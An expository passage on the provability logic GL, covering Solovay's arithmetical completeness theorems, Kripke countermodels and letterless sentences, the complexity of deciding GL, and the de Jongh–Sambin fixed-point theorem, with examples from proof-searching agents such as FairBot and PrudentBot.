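Number the worlds from 1 to n, with 1 as the root, and add a world 0 with arrows to all the others. Solovay defines a function h that starts at world 0 and goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... in order. Suppose h is at world i when it reaches the number m. If i has an arrow to a world j and m codes a PA proof that h does not settle at j, then h moves to j. Otherwise it stays at i. So h moves to a world only when PA proves that it will not settle there. This definition refers to h itself, which the diagonal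 lemma allows.

Since the arrows never form a loop, h can move at most n times, so it settles somewhere. Let Sᵢ be the sentence that h settles at world i. PA proves that exactly one of S₀, …, Sₙ is true, and it also proves the following:

- **If i has an arrow to j, then Sᵢ → ¬□¬Sⱼ.** If PA proves ¬Sⱼ, it has proofs of it with arbitrarily large codes, because anyone can pad a proof with useless lines. A function waiting at i would eventually reach one of these and move to j.
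- **If i is not 0, then Sᵢ → □(h settles at a world to which i has an arrow).** If h reaches i, PA can verify this by calculation. From there h can only stay or follow arrows. It moved to i because PA proves that it does not stay there, so PA proves that it goes further.

Now let f(p) be the sentence that h settles at one of the worlds where p is true. For each world i other than 0 and each formula B in A, PA proves Sᵢ → f(B) if B is true at i, and Sᵢ → ¬f(B) if B is false there. The proof is by induction on the length of the formula, and the only difficult case is □B. If B is true at every world to which i has an arrow, PA proves that f(B) holds if h settles at any of them, so Sᵢ implies □f(B) by the second fact above. If B is false at some world j to which i has an arrow, PA proves f(B) → ¬Sⱼ, so □f(B) implies □¬Sⱼ. Since Sᵢ implies ¬□¬Sⱼ by the first fact, it also implies ¬□f(B).

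Since A is false at world 1, PA proves S₁ → ¬f(A). If PA also proved f(A), it would prove ¬S₁. The function h never leaves world 0, because if it settled at another world, PA would have proved the false statement that it does not settle there, and PA is sound. So S₀ is true. Since world 0 has an arrow to world 1, it follows that PA does not prove ¬S₁, and therefore does not prove f(A).

For example, the formula □p ∨ □¬p is false at world 1 if this world has arrows to worlds 2 and 3 and p is true only at 2. The translation f(p) is then S₂, the sentence that h settles at world 2, and PA does not prove □S₂ ∨ □¬S₂. PA therefore neither proves nor refutes S₂, since a proof of S₂ or of ¬S₂ would yield a proof of the disjunction. Solovay's theorem thus gives another way to construct sentences that PA cannot decide.

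The proof works because PA can describe the diagram and the function that moves through it. In *Provability Models*, Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda (2025) consider what happens if □A instead means that some fixed propositional theory proves A. Every theorem of GL still holds if the theory includes GL, but no single theory of this kind gives exactly GL. They say this is mainly because such a theory cannot simulate Kripke models, the diagrams that Solovay's proof uses.

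*Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) uses a stronger version of Solovay's formula-by-formula argument, in which a single translation works for all formulas at once, so that PA proves the translation of A only if GL proves A. The sentences this translation assigns to p, q and r have no modal relations to each other beyond those GL requires of all sentences.

For about forty years, every proof of the theorem relied on self-referential sentences like Solovay's. Giovanni Sambin suggested it as an example when a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics discussed important theorems with essentially only one proof. *Solovay's Completeness without Fixed Points* (Pakhomov 2017) later gave a different construction, using sentences that describe the smallest proof of 0 = 1, if there is one.

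Pakhomov illustrates it with the formula ◇v → (◇u → ◇(v ∧ u)), which states that if v and u are each consistent with PA, then so is their conjunction. Define the count of a number x as the number of times one can apply the operation y ↦ 2ʸ, starting from 0, before the result exceeds x. Let f(v) be the sentence that PA proves 0 = 1 and the smallest code of such a proof has an even count. Let f(u) be the same sentence with "odd" in place of "even". Both are false, because PA is consistent, and PA proves that they exclude each other. But PA refutes neither of them, so it does not prove the translation of the formula. The sentences are explicit, though Pakhomov's proof that they work still uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

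*Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (Becker and Sierra Miranda, 2026) keeps Solovay's method of embedding a finite tree in arithmetic but obtains the tree without Segerberg's result. It treats the search for a proof of A as a game in which a verifier tries to complete a proof and a refuter tries to block it. The game always ends after finitely many moves, so one player has a winning strategy. If GL does not prove A, the refuter has a winning strategy, which forms the finite tree. This approach also handles ER, a logic with separate boxes for two theories, where the second proves that the first one's theorems are true. No class of Kripke diagrams matches ER, which complicated earlier completeness proofs.

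### Truths that PA does not prove

FairBot defects against DefectBot because □⊥ is false, but GL does not prove ¬□⊥. We can reason about such cases in a companion logic that Solovay introduced, called S or GLS. Its axioms are all the theorems of GL and all formulas of the form □A → A, and its only rule is modus ponens.

Solovay's second theorem states that S proves A exactly when f(A) is true for every translation f. This requires PA to be sound, because otherwise some translation of □A → A would be false. S proves ¬□⊥ because it is the instance □⊥ → ⊥ of the schema □A → A. By chaining instances of this schema, S also proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ for every n.

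S cannot include the necessitation rule. The rule would turn the true formula ¬□⊥ into □¬□⊥, which falsely states that PA proves its own consistency. People who trust PA can therefore accept a theorem of S about an agent, but an agent that searches for proofs in PA may be unable to prove it.

Whether S proves a formula A reduces to a question about GL. S proves A exactly when GL proves that the implications □B → B, for all boxed formulas □B occurring in A, together imply A. For example, S proves ¬□⊥, because its only boxed formula is □⊥ and (□⊥ → ⊥) → ¬□⊥ is a tautology.

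### Stronger theories with the same box

Some agents also search for proofs in PA+1 or PA+2, and GL needs no new symbols for these theories. PA+n is PA with the extra axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, so it proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ. PA can verify this equivalence. Hence the formula for "PA+n proves φ" is

□(¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ).

For n = 0 the condition ¬⊥ is trivially true, and the formula is equivalent to □φ.

This notation also makes it easy to confirm that Löb's theorem holds for PA+n. Let ψ be ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ, so that □ψ means that PA+n proves φ. The statement that PA+n proves "if PA+n proves φ, then φ" becomes □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → (□ψ → φ)). Swapping the two conditions gives □(□ψ → ψ), and □ψ follows by Löb's axiom.

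PrudentBot, another agent from Barasz and colleagues, uses both PA and PA+1. It cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. With PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot, this becomes

PA ⊢ [PB(X) = C] ↔ (□[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DB) = C])).

In GL, with a variable for each of the three statements about moves, it is simply p ↔ (□q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r)).

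If X is FairBot, PA proves that r is equivalent to □⊥, so the condition about DefectBot becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥). This holds because the formula inside the outer box is a tautology.

### Which theories GL fits

Solovay's theorem applies to many theories besides PA. His proof requires only that the theory be Σ₁-sound, which is weaker than being fully sound. A Σ₁-sound theory never falsely proves that there is a number with some property that a computer can check by a bounded calculation. The end of the proof uses this condition to show that h stays at world 0. If h settled at another world i, the theory would prove that h moves on from i, which is a false claim of this kind.

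The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Dick de Jongh and others with showing in 1991 that GL exactly describes provability in every Σ₁-sound theory that extends IΔ₀+EXP, provided that the box translates to a natural provability formula for the theory. IΔ₀+EXP is much weaker than PA. It allows induction only for formulas whose quantifiers all have explicit bounds and adds the axiom that 2ˣ exists for every x.

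At the strong end, *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) includes Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), with or without the axiom of choice, if it is Σ₁-sound. For ZF, the variables can stand for any sentences of set theory, not only sentences about numbers. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) explains that this makes no difference because the derivability conditions hold for all sentences of set theory, and the translations that Solovay's proof needs are already among the arithmetical ones.

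PA and ZF have the same provability logic, so a calculation in GL about agents that search for proofs in PA also applies if the agents all search in ZF. For the same reason, GL cannot distinguish the two theories.

A consistent theory that is not Σ₁-sound can have a different logic. One example is PA with the added axiom □⊥. The box for provability in this extended theory obeys both GL and □⊥, because the theory proves its own inconsistency. It therefore proves of each sentence that the sentence has a proof.

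It is not known whether GL is the provability logic of IΔ₀+Ω₁, a theory of bounded arithmetic slightly weaker than IΔ₀+EXP. It replaces the axiom that 2ˣ always exists with the weaker axiom that x raised to the power log x always exists. GL is sound for this theory, but the only completeness results are partial ones that Alessandro Berarducci and Rineke Verbrugge published in 1993. The answer may depend on unsolved problems in computational complexity.

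One difficulty is the step in Solovay's proof where PA verifies that h has reached a world. This step relies on the general principle that if a number with a checkable property exists, the theory proves that one exists. Saitou and Noguchi (2026) note in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* that it is still open whether this principle holds in S¹₂, another weak theory of bounded arithmetic.

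Whichever theory it is applied to, GL has no quantifiers, so it cannot express principles such as "if PA proves that every number has a property, then PA proves it of each number". Valery Vardanyan showed in 1986 that no algorithm can list all the valid principles of provability once the language includes quantifiers, so GL has no quantified counterpart with a computable set of axioms.

### The proof in Lean

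In September 2026 Saitou and Noguchi reported computer-checked proofs of these results in Lean 4, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its basic rules. They formalized Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem, both of Solovay's theorems, and Lev Beklemishev's classification of all the logics that arise when one theory reasons about provability in another.

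The Lean version of Solovay's first theorem assumes that a suitably simple formula of arithmetic can define the theory's axioms, that the theory is Σ₁-sound, and that it includes IΣ₁, which is PA with induction restricted to statements that some number passes a bounded check. The second theorem requires the theory to be sound. The best proofs on paper need only IΔ₀+EXP, which is weaker than IΣ₁, so they cover more theories than the Lean result. The Lean formalization also proves that PA meets all three conditions, so the first theorem holds for PA without further assumptions.

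Earlier projects had mechanized parts of this work. Russell O'Connor's took several facts needed for the second incompleteness theorem as axioms, and Lawrence Paulson's used finite sets instead of arithmetic. In *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021), Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi used the proof assistant HOL Light to check the link between GL and finite diagrams. Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier mechanization that proved the incompleteness theorems fully within arithmetic or connected GL to arithmetic.

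The main obstacle to formalizing these proofs in Lean is that they concern what a theory proves about its own proofs. A direct approach would require working in one formal system inside another, which is itself inside Lean. Saitou and Noguchi avoid much of this by showing that a sentence is true in every model of the theory. The theory then proves the sentence by the completeness theorem of first-order logic (a different result from Solovay's).

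They wrote the proofs of the incompleteness theorems and of Solovay's first theorem without AI-generated code, and finished the last of these in April 2025. For the classification theorem, they decided on the strategy and the formal statements and had the AI model Claude write most of the detailed proofs. This work and a reorganization of the code took about three weeks. The Lean proof of the version of Solovay's theorem that uses one translation for all formulas still has gaps.

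## Kripke models: testing provability on finite diagrams

A derivation from the axioms shows that GL proves a formula, but failing to find one does not show that GL can't prove it. Kripke models, named after the logician Saul Kripke, can show that a formula is unprovable. They are the diagrams of worlds and arrows from Solovay's proof, and we can work out whether a formula is true or false at each world. If a formula is false at some world in a diagram of the right kind, GL does not prove it. For formulas without variables, we only need to fill in a short row of truth values.

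### Worlds and what they see

A *frame* is a non-empty set of points, called worlds, together with a relation that fixes which worlds each world *sees*. In a drawing, an arrow from w to x means that w sees x. A *model* is a frame with a valuation, which fixes the worlds at which each propositional variable is true. The truth values of all other formulas follow from three rules:

- ⊥ is false at every world.
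- A → B is false at w if A is true at w and B is false at w. Otherwise it is true at w.
- □A is true at w if A is true at every world that w sees. Otherwise it is false at w.

Since ◇A abbreviates ¬□¬A, it is true at w if w sees at least one world where A is true.

Suppose that w sees only x, that x sees nothing, and that p is true at x but not at w. Then □p is true at w, because p is true at the only world that w sees. But p is false at w, so □p → p is false there. At x, both □p and □¬p are true, because x sees no world where p or ¬p is false.

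A world in a model of GL is better thought of as a hypothesis about what PA proves than as a way the universe might have been, which is how philosophers often think of worlds when they use similar diagrams to study necessity. The hypothesis may be false, but PA cannot refute it. For example, at any world with no worlds accessible from it, □A is true for every A, so even □⊥ is true, although PA is consistent.

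### The frames that fit Löb's axiom

A formula is *valid* on a frame if it is true at every world under every valuation. Tautologies and the distribution axiom are valid on all frames, but Löb's axiom, □(□p → p) → □p, is not. It fails at a world that sees only itself if p is false there. In that case □p is false, so □p → p is true. Then □(□p → p) is also true, which makes the axiom false.

Löb's axiom is valid on exactly the frames that are *transitive* and have no infinite path (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A frame is transitive if, whenever w sees x and x sees y, w also sees y. An infinite path is an endless sequence of worlds, each of which sees the next. A path may visit the same world twice, so the second condition also rules out loops.

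Suppose a frame meets both conditions and □p is false at some world w. Then w sees a world where p is false. If that world sees another world where p is false, we move there, and we repeat this until we reach a world x that sees no world where p is false. We must reach one because there is no infinite path. By transitivity, w sees x. At x, □p is true but p is false, so □p → p is false. Hence □(□p → p) is false at w, and Löb's axiom is true there.

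Now suppose the frame has an infinite path, and let p be false at the worlds on the path and true everywhere else. Each world on the path sees the next one, so □p is false there and □p → p is true. At all other worlds p is true, and so is □p → p. Therefore □(□p → p) is true at the first world of the path, but □p is false there, so Löb's axiom fails.

Finally, suppose the frame is not transitive, so that w sees x and x sees y, but w does not see y. Let p be false only at x and y. Then □p is false at w because w sees x. But □p → p is true at every world w sees. It is true at x because x sees y, which makes □p false there, and at the others because p is true. Again □(□p → p) is true at w and □p is false.

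A finite transitive frame has no infinite paths exactly when it is *irreflexive*, meaning that no world sees itself. An infinite path through finitely many worlds must return to some world, and by transitivity that world then sees itself.

GL's rules preserve validity on a frame, so everything GL proves is true at every world of every transitive frame without infinite paths. If a formula is false at even one world in a model on such a frame, GL does not prove it. The model with the two worlds w and x shows that GL does not prove □p → p, and a world that sees nothing shows that GL does not prove ¬□⊥.

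### Segerberg's theorem and decidability

Segerberg's theorem gives the converse. Every formula that GL does not prove is false at some world of a finite, transitive and irreflexive model, called a *countermodel*. The countermodel can always be a tree with the formula false at its root. Dick de Jongh and Kripke each proved the theorem independently of Segerberg, and Solovay's proof starts from it.

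GL is decidable because every formula has either a proof or a finite countermodel. A computer that lists GL's proofs and the finite models side by side will eventually find one or the other. The search has no time limit known in advance, but we can obtain one by showing that every formula with a countermodel has a small one.

Suppose A is false at a world r. If a boxed formula □B that occurs in A is also false at r, then r sees a world where B is false. As in the proof for Löb's axiom, we can choose this world so that B is true at every world it sees, which makes □B true there. We repeat this for each boxed formula in A that is false at r, do the same from each chosen world, and discard all the other worlds. By transitivity, a boxed formula that is true at one world stays true at every world further along, and each step makes at least one more of them true. If A contains k different boxed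 formulas, the process therefore stops after at most k steps along any path, and no world needs more than k chosen successors.

Every formula that occurs in A keeps its truth value at the worlds that remain. A true □B stays true because we only removed worlds, and a false □B stays false because we kept a world where B is false. So a computer can decide whether GL proves A by checking all trees up to this size, with every valuation of A's variables.

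Segerberg's theorem holds for single formulas but does not extend to infinite sets of assumptions. One counterexample is the set ◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), and so on. Any finite number of these formulas can be true together at a world at the start of a long enough path, but all of them together require an infinite path, which no suitable model contains. Yet GL cannot derive a contradiction from them, because a derivation uses only finitely many assumptions. This limit does not affect the analysis of two agents, whose definitions are finite formulas.

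### Sentences without variables

Valuations have no effect on a letterless sentence, such as □⊥ or ¬□□⊥. Its truth value at a world depends only on the world's *height*, which is the length of the longest path that starts from that world. A world that sees nothing has height 0. Saitou and Noguchi call this number the world's rank.

A world of height n sees worlds of every height from 0 to n − 1, and none of any other height. By transitivity, it sees every later world on its longest path, and these have heights n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0. It cannot see a world of height n or more, since it would then have a path longer than n.

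It follows that a letterless sentence has the same truth value at all worlds of the same height. This is clear for ⊥, and the connectives preserve it. If it holds for A, it also holds for □A, because □A is true at height n exactly when A is true at every height below n. We can therefore check letterless sentences on one chain of worlds 0, 1, 2, …, where the worlds accessible from n are those numbered below n, instead of checking all finite models.

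On this chain □⊥ is true only at 0, since every other world sees 0, where ⊥ is false. The sentence □□⊥ is true at 0 and 1, and in general **□ⁿ⊥ is true exactly at the heights below n**.

Any letterless sentence is true either at only finitely many heights or at all but finitely many. The Boolean connectives preserve this property, so only the box remains to be checked. If A is true at every height, then so is □A. Otherwise, let m be the lowest height at which A is false. Then □A is true at heights 0 to m and false at all greater heights, so it has the same truth values as □ᵐ⁺¹⊥.

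The same argument shows how to simplify a letterless sentence by replacing each boxed sentence in it, from the inside out, with ⊤ or some □ⁿ⊥. The result combines sentences of the form □ⁿ⊥ using ordinary connectives, and GL proves it equivalent to the original. *On GL* (Boolos, 2010) describes this normal form theorem as one of the oldest results in provability logic. A normal form can also be read directly from the heights, because □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true only at height n.

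If the boxes in a sentence are nested at most d deep, its truth value is the same at every height from d up, so only heights up to d need checking. This is because each layer of boxes can delay the point at which the value settles by at most one height.

The first example is ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, which means that if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. The formula's boxes are nested two deep, so it is enough to check heights 0, 1 and 2.

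| Height | 0 | 1 | 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false |
| ¬□¬□⊥ | false | true | true |
| ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥ | true | true | true |

The formula in the third row is true at height 0 because that world sees nothing. It is false at every other height because those worlds see the world at height 0, where ¬□⊥ is false. The whole sentence is true at every height, so GL proves it.

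The second example is □□⊥ → □⊥, which means that if PA proves its own inconsistency, then PA is inconsistent. The last row of the table puts a box in front of this sentence.

| Height | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ | true | false | true | true |
| □(□□⊥ → □⊥) | true | true | false | false |

This time the sentence fails only at height 1. The last row matches the row for □□⊥, so GL proves that □(□□⊥ → □⊥) and □□⊥ are equivalent. One direction is an instance of Löb's axiom, with □⊥ for p.

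### From heights to what PA proves

A letterless sentence has only one translation into arithmetic, so by Segerberg's and Solovay's theorems, its row of truth values determines whether PA proves that translation.

| Claim about a letterless sentence A | Test |
|---|---|
| PA proves A | A is true at every height |
| PA+n proves A | A is true at every height from n up |
| A is true in arithmetic | A is true at all sufficiently large heights |

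The first line holds because PA proves A exactly when GL does, and GL proves A exactly when A is true at every height. The second holds because PA+n proves A exactly when PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → A. Since ¬□ⁿ⊥ is false below height n and true from n up, this implication is true at every height exactly when A is true at every height from n up.

For the third line, suppose A is true at every height from some n up. Then PA+n proves A, and PA+n is sound, so A is true. Otherwise, A is false at all large heights, since its truth value eventually settles. The same argument applied to ¬A then shows that A is false.

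The sentence ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, which formalizes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem within PA, passes the first test, so PA proves it. The sentence □□⊥ → □⊥ is true in arithmetic, and PA+2 proves it, but neither PA nor PA+1 does, because it fails at height 1. We can also check this directly in PA+1, where ¬□⊥ is an axiom. There the sentence is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA+1, so PA+1 cannot prove it.

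No height matches arithmetic exactly, because □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true at height n but false in arithmetic. At height 0, for example, □⊥ is true. Each letterless sentence nevertheless has its arithmetical truth value at every large enough height. If its boxes are nested at most d deep, PA+d proves either the sentence or its negation. We can therefore work out the moves of many agents from truth values at large enough heights.

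The tests have to change for a theory that proves its own inconsistency, □⊥, or proves □ⁿ⊥ for some larger n, where the box now stands for provability in that theory. If n is the smallest such number, the theory's provability logic is GL plus the axiom □ⁿ⊥, a result of Albert Visser's that Saitou and Noguchi verified in Lean. The theory therefore proves a letterless sentence about its own provability exactly when the sentence is true at every height below n. For PA with the false axiom □⊥, n is 1, so only height 0 needs checking.

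### How hard it is to decide GL

The bounded search for a countermodel always ends, but the number of trees to check can be enormous. A better method searches a tree one branch at a time, which saves memory but can still take a long time. A problem belongs to the class PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory at most polynomial in the length of the input. Such a problem is *PSPACE-complete* if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Many complexity theorists believe that no PSPACE-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

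Deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete. Richard Ladner proved the same for several other modal logics in 1977, including K, which is GL without Löb's axiom. His paper did not mention GL, but Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, describes the result for GL as easy to prove.

The problem remains PSPACE-complete even when formulas are limited to one variable, as Vítězslav Švejdar showed in a 2003 paper. One variable is enough because worlds that agree on its truth value can still differ in which worlds are accessible from them, so different formulas in that one variable can replace different variables.

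The problem is much easier for sentences without variables. It can then be solved in polynomial time, for example by filling in a table of heights. The table has one row for each part of the sentence and one column for each height from 0 to the depth of nesting. The number of rows and the number of columns are each at most the length of the sentence, and each entry takes little work.

| Formulas allowed | Deciding whether GL proves them |
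|---|---|
| any number of variables | PSPACE-complete |
| one variable | PSPACE-complete |
| no variables | polynomial time |

Removing variables does not always help this much. Rybakov and Shcherbakov (2025), in *Logics with the axiom of convergence*, note that K remains PSPACE-complete without variables, as does K4, which adds only the axiom □p → □□p to K. Letterless sentences can distinguish worlds only by height in GL, but they can describe much more complicated patterns in these weaker logics. In some other logics, letterless sentences are easy to decide because each is equivalent to ⊤ or ⊥. *Complexity of the variable-free fragments of non-normal modal logics (extended version)* (2025) points out that GL's are easy even though infinitely many of them are inequivalent.

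Adding operators to GL can make letterless sentences hard to decide again. Japaridze's logic GLP has infinitely many boxes, for increasingly strong notions of provability. Pakhomov proved that deciding its letterless sentences is PSPACE-complete, although a polynomial-time algorithm exists for any fixed number of boxes. *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* (2020) translates one-variable formulas of GL into letterless sentences of IL, which adds to GL an operator for whether one theory can interpret another. Deciding these letterless sentences is therefore at least as hard as deciding one-variable formulas of GL. Agents that search for proofs in PA+1 or PA+2 avoid this difficulty, because GL can express provability in these theories with its single box.

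The worst case may not matter in practice for agents with short definitions. *A primer on provability logic* reports that Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program to calculate what two such agents do against each other. The program was fast enough to check the examples in the paper on robust cooperation.

### Proof search with less memory

GL is in PSPACE, but a particular proof-search method may still use far more memory than necessary. Maggesi and Perini Brogi's decision procedure in HOL Light could use an exponential amount, and they named a polynomial bound as the ideal goal. Francesca Poggiolesi had earlier asked how to decide GL with a related proof system, based on structures called tree-hypersequents. In June 2026, Lyon and Taher answered her question in *Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* with an algorithm that uses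 only polynomial memory.

A sequent is a pair of sets of formulas. In a search for a countermodel, the first set contains formulas assumed true at a world and the second contains formulas assumed false. A tree-hypersequent is a tree of sequents, one for each world of a possible countermodel. To test A, the algorithm starts with one world where A is false and applies these rules:

1. If B → C is false at a world, make B true and C false there.
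2. If B → C is true at a world, consider two cases, one with C true and one with B false.
3. If □B is true at a world, make both B and □B true at the next world.
4. If □B is false at a world, add a new world where B is false and □B is true.

If every case leads to a contradiction, A has no countermodel, and the record of the search yields a proof of A. The last rule builds in Löb's axiom, since a world where B is false and □B is true is the kind we chose when making a countermodel small. The rule also guarantees that the search ends, because once □B is true at a world, it stays true at every later world on that path, and the search never has to make □B false there again.

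The memory problem arises because the search branches in two ways. The second rule splits it into cases, and within each case the worlds form a tree. Lyon and Taher avoid storing all of this by following one case and one line of worlds at a time. If several boxed formulas are false at a world, each needs its own new world, but the new worlds place no constraints on one another, so the algorithm can explore one, erase it and move on to the next. A contradiction along any one of these lines rules out the current case, whereas both cases from the second rule must lead to contradictions. If A has N subformulas, no line has more than N steps, and memory use grows at most in proportion to N⁴.

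The formula ◇p → □((p → q) → q) is false at a world x if ◇p is true there and □((p → q) → q) is false. The first condition requires x to see a world y where p is true. The second requires x to see a world z where p → q is true and q is false, so p must also be false at z. Neither condition produces a contradiction, so the algorithm shows that GL does not prove the formula. Combining them gives a countermodel in which x sees y and z, p is true only at y, and q is true nowhere.

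The algorithm returns only "true" or "false" and never assembles this model, because a countermodel can be exponentially large and storing one would use up the memory saved. Lyon and Taher combine the lines into a model only in their proof that the algorithm is correct. Their result leaves the known difficulty of GL unchanged, and they note that polynomial memory is straightforward to achieve with ordinary sequents. The result shows that the more expressive tree-based systems do not need exponential memory either, and that every theorem of GL has a proof in Poggiolesi's system in which the worlds at each step form a single line.

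## The fixed-point theorem: solving self-referential definitions

The height of a letterless sentence determines what PA proves about it, but sentences about agents do not start out letterless. PA proves that [FB(FB) = C] is equivalent to its own provability, so the unknown sentence appears on both sides of the equivalence, just as x appears on both sides of x = 6 − x, whose solution is 3. The fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in the mid-1970s, shows how to solve self-referential equations in GL.

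### What the theorem adds to the diagonal lemma

A formula φ(p) is *modalized in p* if every occurrence of p lies inside a box. The formulas ¬□p and □(p → q) are modalized in p. The formula p ∧ □p is not, because its first p stands outside the box. The theorem states:

If φ(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula H without p such that GL ⊢ H ↔ φ(H).

H is a *fixed point* of φ, since putting H into φ gives back something equivalent to H. H contains only variables that occur in φ, other than p. If p is the only variable in φ, then H is letterless, and its truth values at each height show whether PA proves it.

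The diagonal lemma also gives, for every such φ, a sentence D with PA ⊢ D ↔ φ(D). The lemma applies because p occurs only inside boxes, so φ(p) depends only on which sentences built from p have proofs, and arithmetic can express φ(p) as a property of p's code number. But D is a long statement about substituting numbers into formulas, and the lemma doesn't show whether D is true or provable.

For p ↔ ¬□p, the lemma gives Gödel's sentence, and the fixed-point theorem gives ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. *Lewisian Fixed Points I* (2019) calls this statement "the explicit form of the Gödel sentence". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem shows that self-reference is "not really necessary", because an ordinary formula can replace the self-referential one.

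### Equations that begin with a box

The simplest equations have the form p ↔ □B(p). To solve one, replace the p on the right with ⊤:

H = □B(⊤).

When p is the only variable, we can use heights to show why this works. Suppose p satisfies the equation, and let m be the lowest height at which B(p) is false. Then □B(p), and therefore p, is true at heights 0 to m and false above m. The truth value of B(p) at heights up to m depends only on p's values at those heights, where p is always true. So B(p) and B(⊤) agree up to m, and m is also the lowest height at which B(⊤) is false. Therefore □B(⊤), like p, is true at exactly the heights 0 to m. If B(p) is never false, p is true at every height, so replacing it with ⊤ changes nothing.

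A derivation in GL covers formulas with other variables as well. It relies on a substitution principle: if A and A′ are equivalent at a world and at every world it sees, then replacing A with A′ in any formula F leaves F's truth value at that world unchanged. In symbols, GL proves

(A ↔ A′) ∧ □(A ↔ A′) → (F(A) ↔ F(A′)).

*Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2026) gives the derivation for a logic with two boxes. The one-box version is as follows, where H stands for □B(⊤).

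| Line | GL proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H → □H | H begins with a box, and □A → □□A |
| 2 | H → (H ↔ ⊤) ∧ □(H ↔ ⊤) | line 1 |
| 3 | H → (□B(H) ↔ □B(⊤)) | substitution, from line 2 |
| 4 | H → □B(H) | line 3, since □B(⊤) is H |
| 5 | H → (B(H) ↔ B(⊤)) | substitution, from line 2 |
| 6 | B(H) → (H → B(⊤)) | line 5, rearranged |
| 7 | □B(H) → □(H → B(⊤)) | necessitation and distribution, from line 6 |
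| 8 | □(H → B(⊤)) → H | Löb's axiom, since H is □B(⊤) |
| 9 | □B(H) → H | lines 7 and 8 |

Lines 4 and 9 together give H ↔ □B(H).

Weaker axioms can also guarantee solutions, but not such simple ones. Lorenzo Sacchetti studied the logics that replace Löb's axiom with □(□ⁿp → p) → □p for some n of 2 or more. In these logics, □B(⊤) is not always a solution. Sacchetti proved that modalized equations still have solutions, but his proof gave no way to find them. Kurahashi and Okawa (2018) supplied a method in *Effectively constructible fixed points in Sacchetti's modal logics of provability*.

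### Equations with boxes further in

A modalized formula need not begin with a box. For example, ¬□p begins with a negation. The general method is to treat each boxed part as a new unknown, solve for the new unknowns one at a time, and put the results back. Kurahashi and Okawa credit this reduction to Per Lindström. For p ↔ ¬□p it takes four steps:

1. Let q stand for the boxed part □p. The equation becomes p ↔ ¬q.
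2. Since q is □p and p is equivalent to ¬q, we get q ↔ □¬q.
3. This equation begins with a box, so replace the q on the right with ⊤. The solution is □¬⊤, which is equivalent to □⊥.
4. Put □⊥ for q in p ↔ ¬q. The solution for p is ¬□⊥.

We can check the answer by substituting ¬□⊥ for p in the original equation, which gives ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥. Both sides are false at height 0 and true at every other height, so GL proves the equivalence.

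An equation with two boxed parts needs two new unknowns. Take p ↔ (¬□p ∧ ¬□¬p), which makes p equivalent to its own undecidability. Let q stand for □p and r for □¬p, so that p ↔ (¬q ∧ ¬r). Putting this into the boxes gives

- q ↔ □(¬q ∧ ¬r)
- r ↔ □(q ∨ r)

We first solve the equation for q, treating r as an ordinary variable. Replacing q on the right with ⊤ gives □(¬⊤ ∧ ¬r), which is equivalent to □⊥. Substituting □⊥ for q in the equation for r gives r ↔ □(□⊥ ∨ r). Its solution is □(□⊥ ∨ ⊤), which is equivalent to ⊤. So p is equivalent to ¬□⊥ ∧ ¬⊤, and therefore to ⊥. PA therefore refutes the sentence, so it is not undecidable.

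The method works for any number of boxed parts, since each round removes one unknown. It also handles nested boxes, because only the outermost ones need new letters.

### Some solved equations

The last column of this table gives the fact that confirms each solution.

| Equation | Solution | Check |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | ⊤ | GL proves □⊤ |
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ |
| p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ | □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ |
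| p ↔ ¬□¬p | ⊥ | ¬□¬⊥ is equivalent to ⊥ |
| p ↔ (□p → q) | □q → q | □(□q → q) is equivalent to □q |
| p ↔ □(p → q) | □q | □(□q → q) is equivalent to □q |

The equation p ↔ □p is Henkin's, and its solution ⊤ agrees with Löb's answer that PA proves every such sentence.

A sentence p that satisfies p ↔ □¬p is equivalent to the statement that p is refutable. In *Fixed points in abstract provability structures*, Kumasaka and Kurahashi (2026) use such a sentence in place of Gödel's original to explain his first incompleteness theorem, and note that some writers call it a Jeroslow sentence. The solution to the equivalence, □⊥, is false, but PA cannot refute it, because refuting it would amount to proving PA consistent.

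A small change to an equation can greatly change its solution. The solution of p ↔ ¬□p is true but unprovable in PA. Adding a negation inside the box gives p ↔ ¬□¬p, which makes p equivalent to its own consistency with PA. PA refutes the solution of this second equation.

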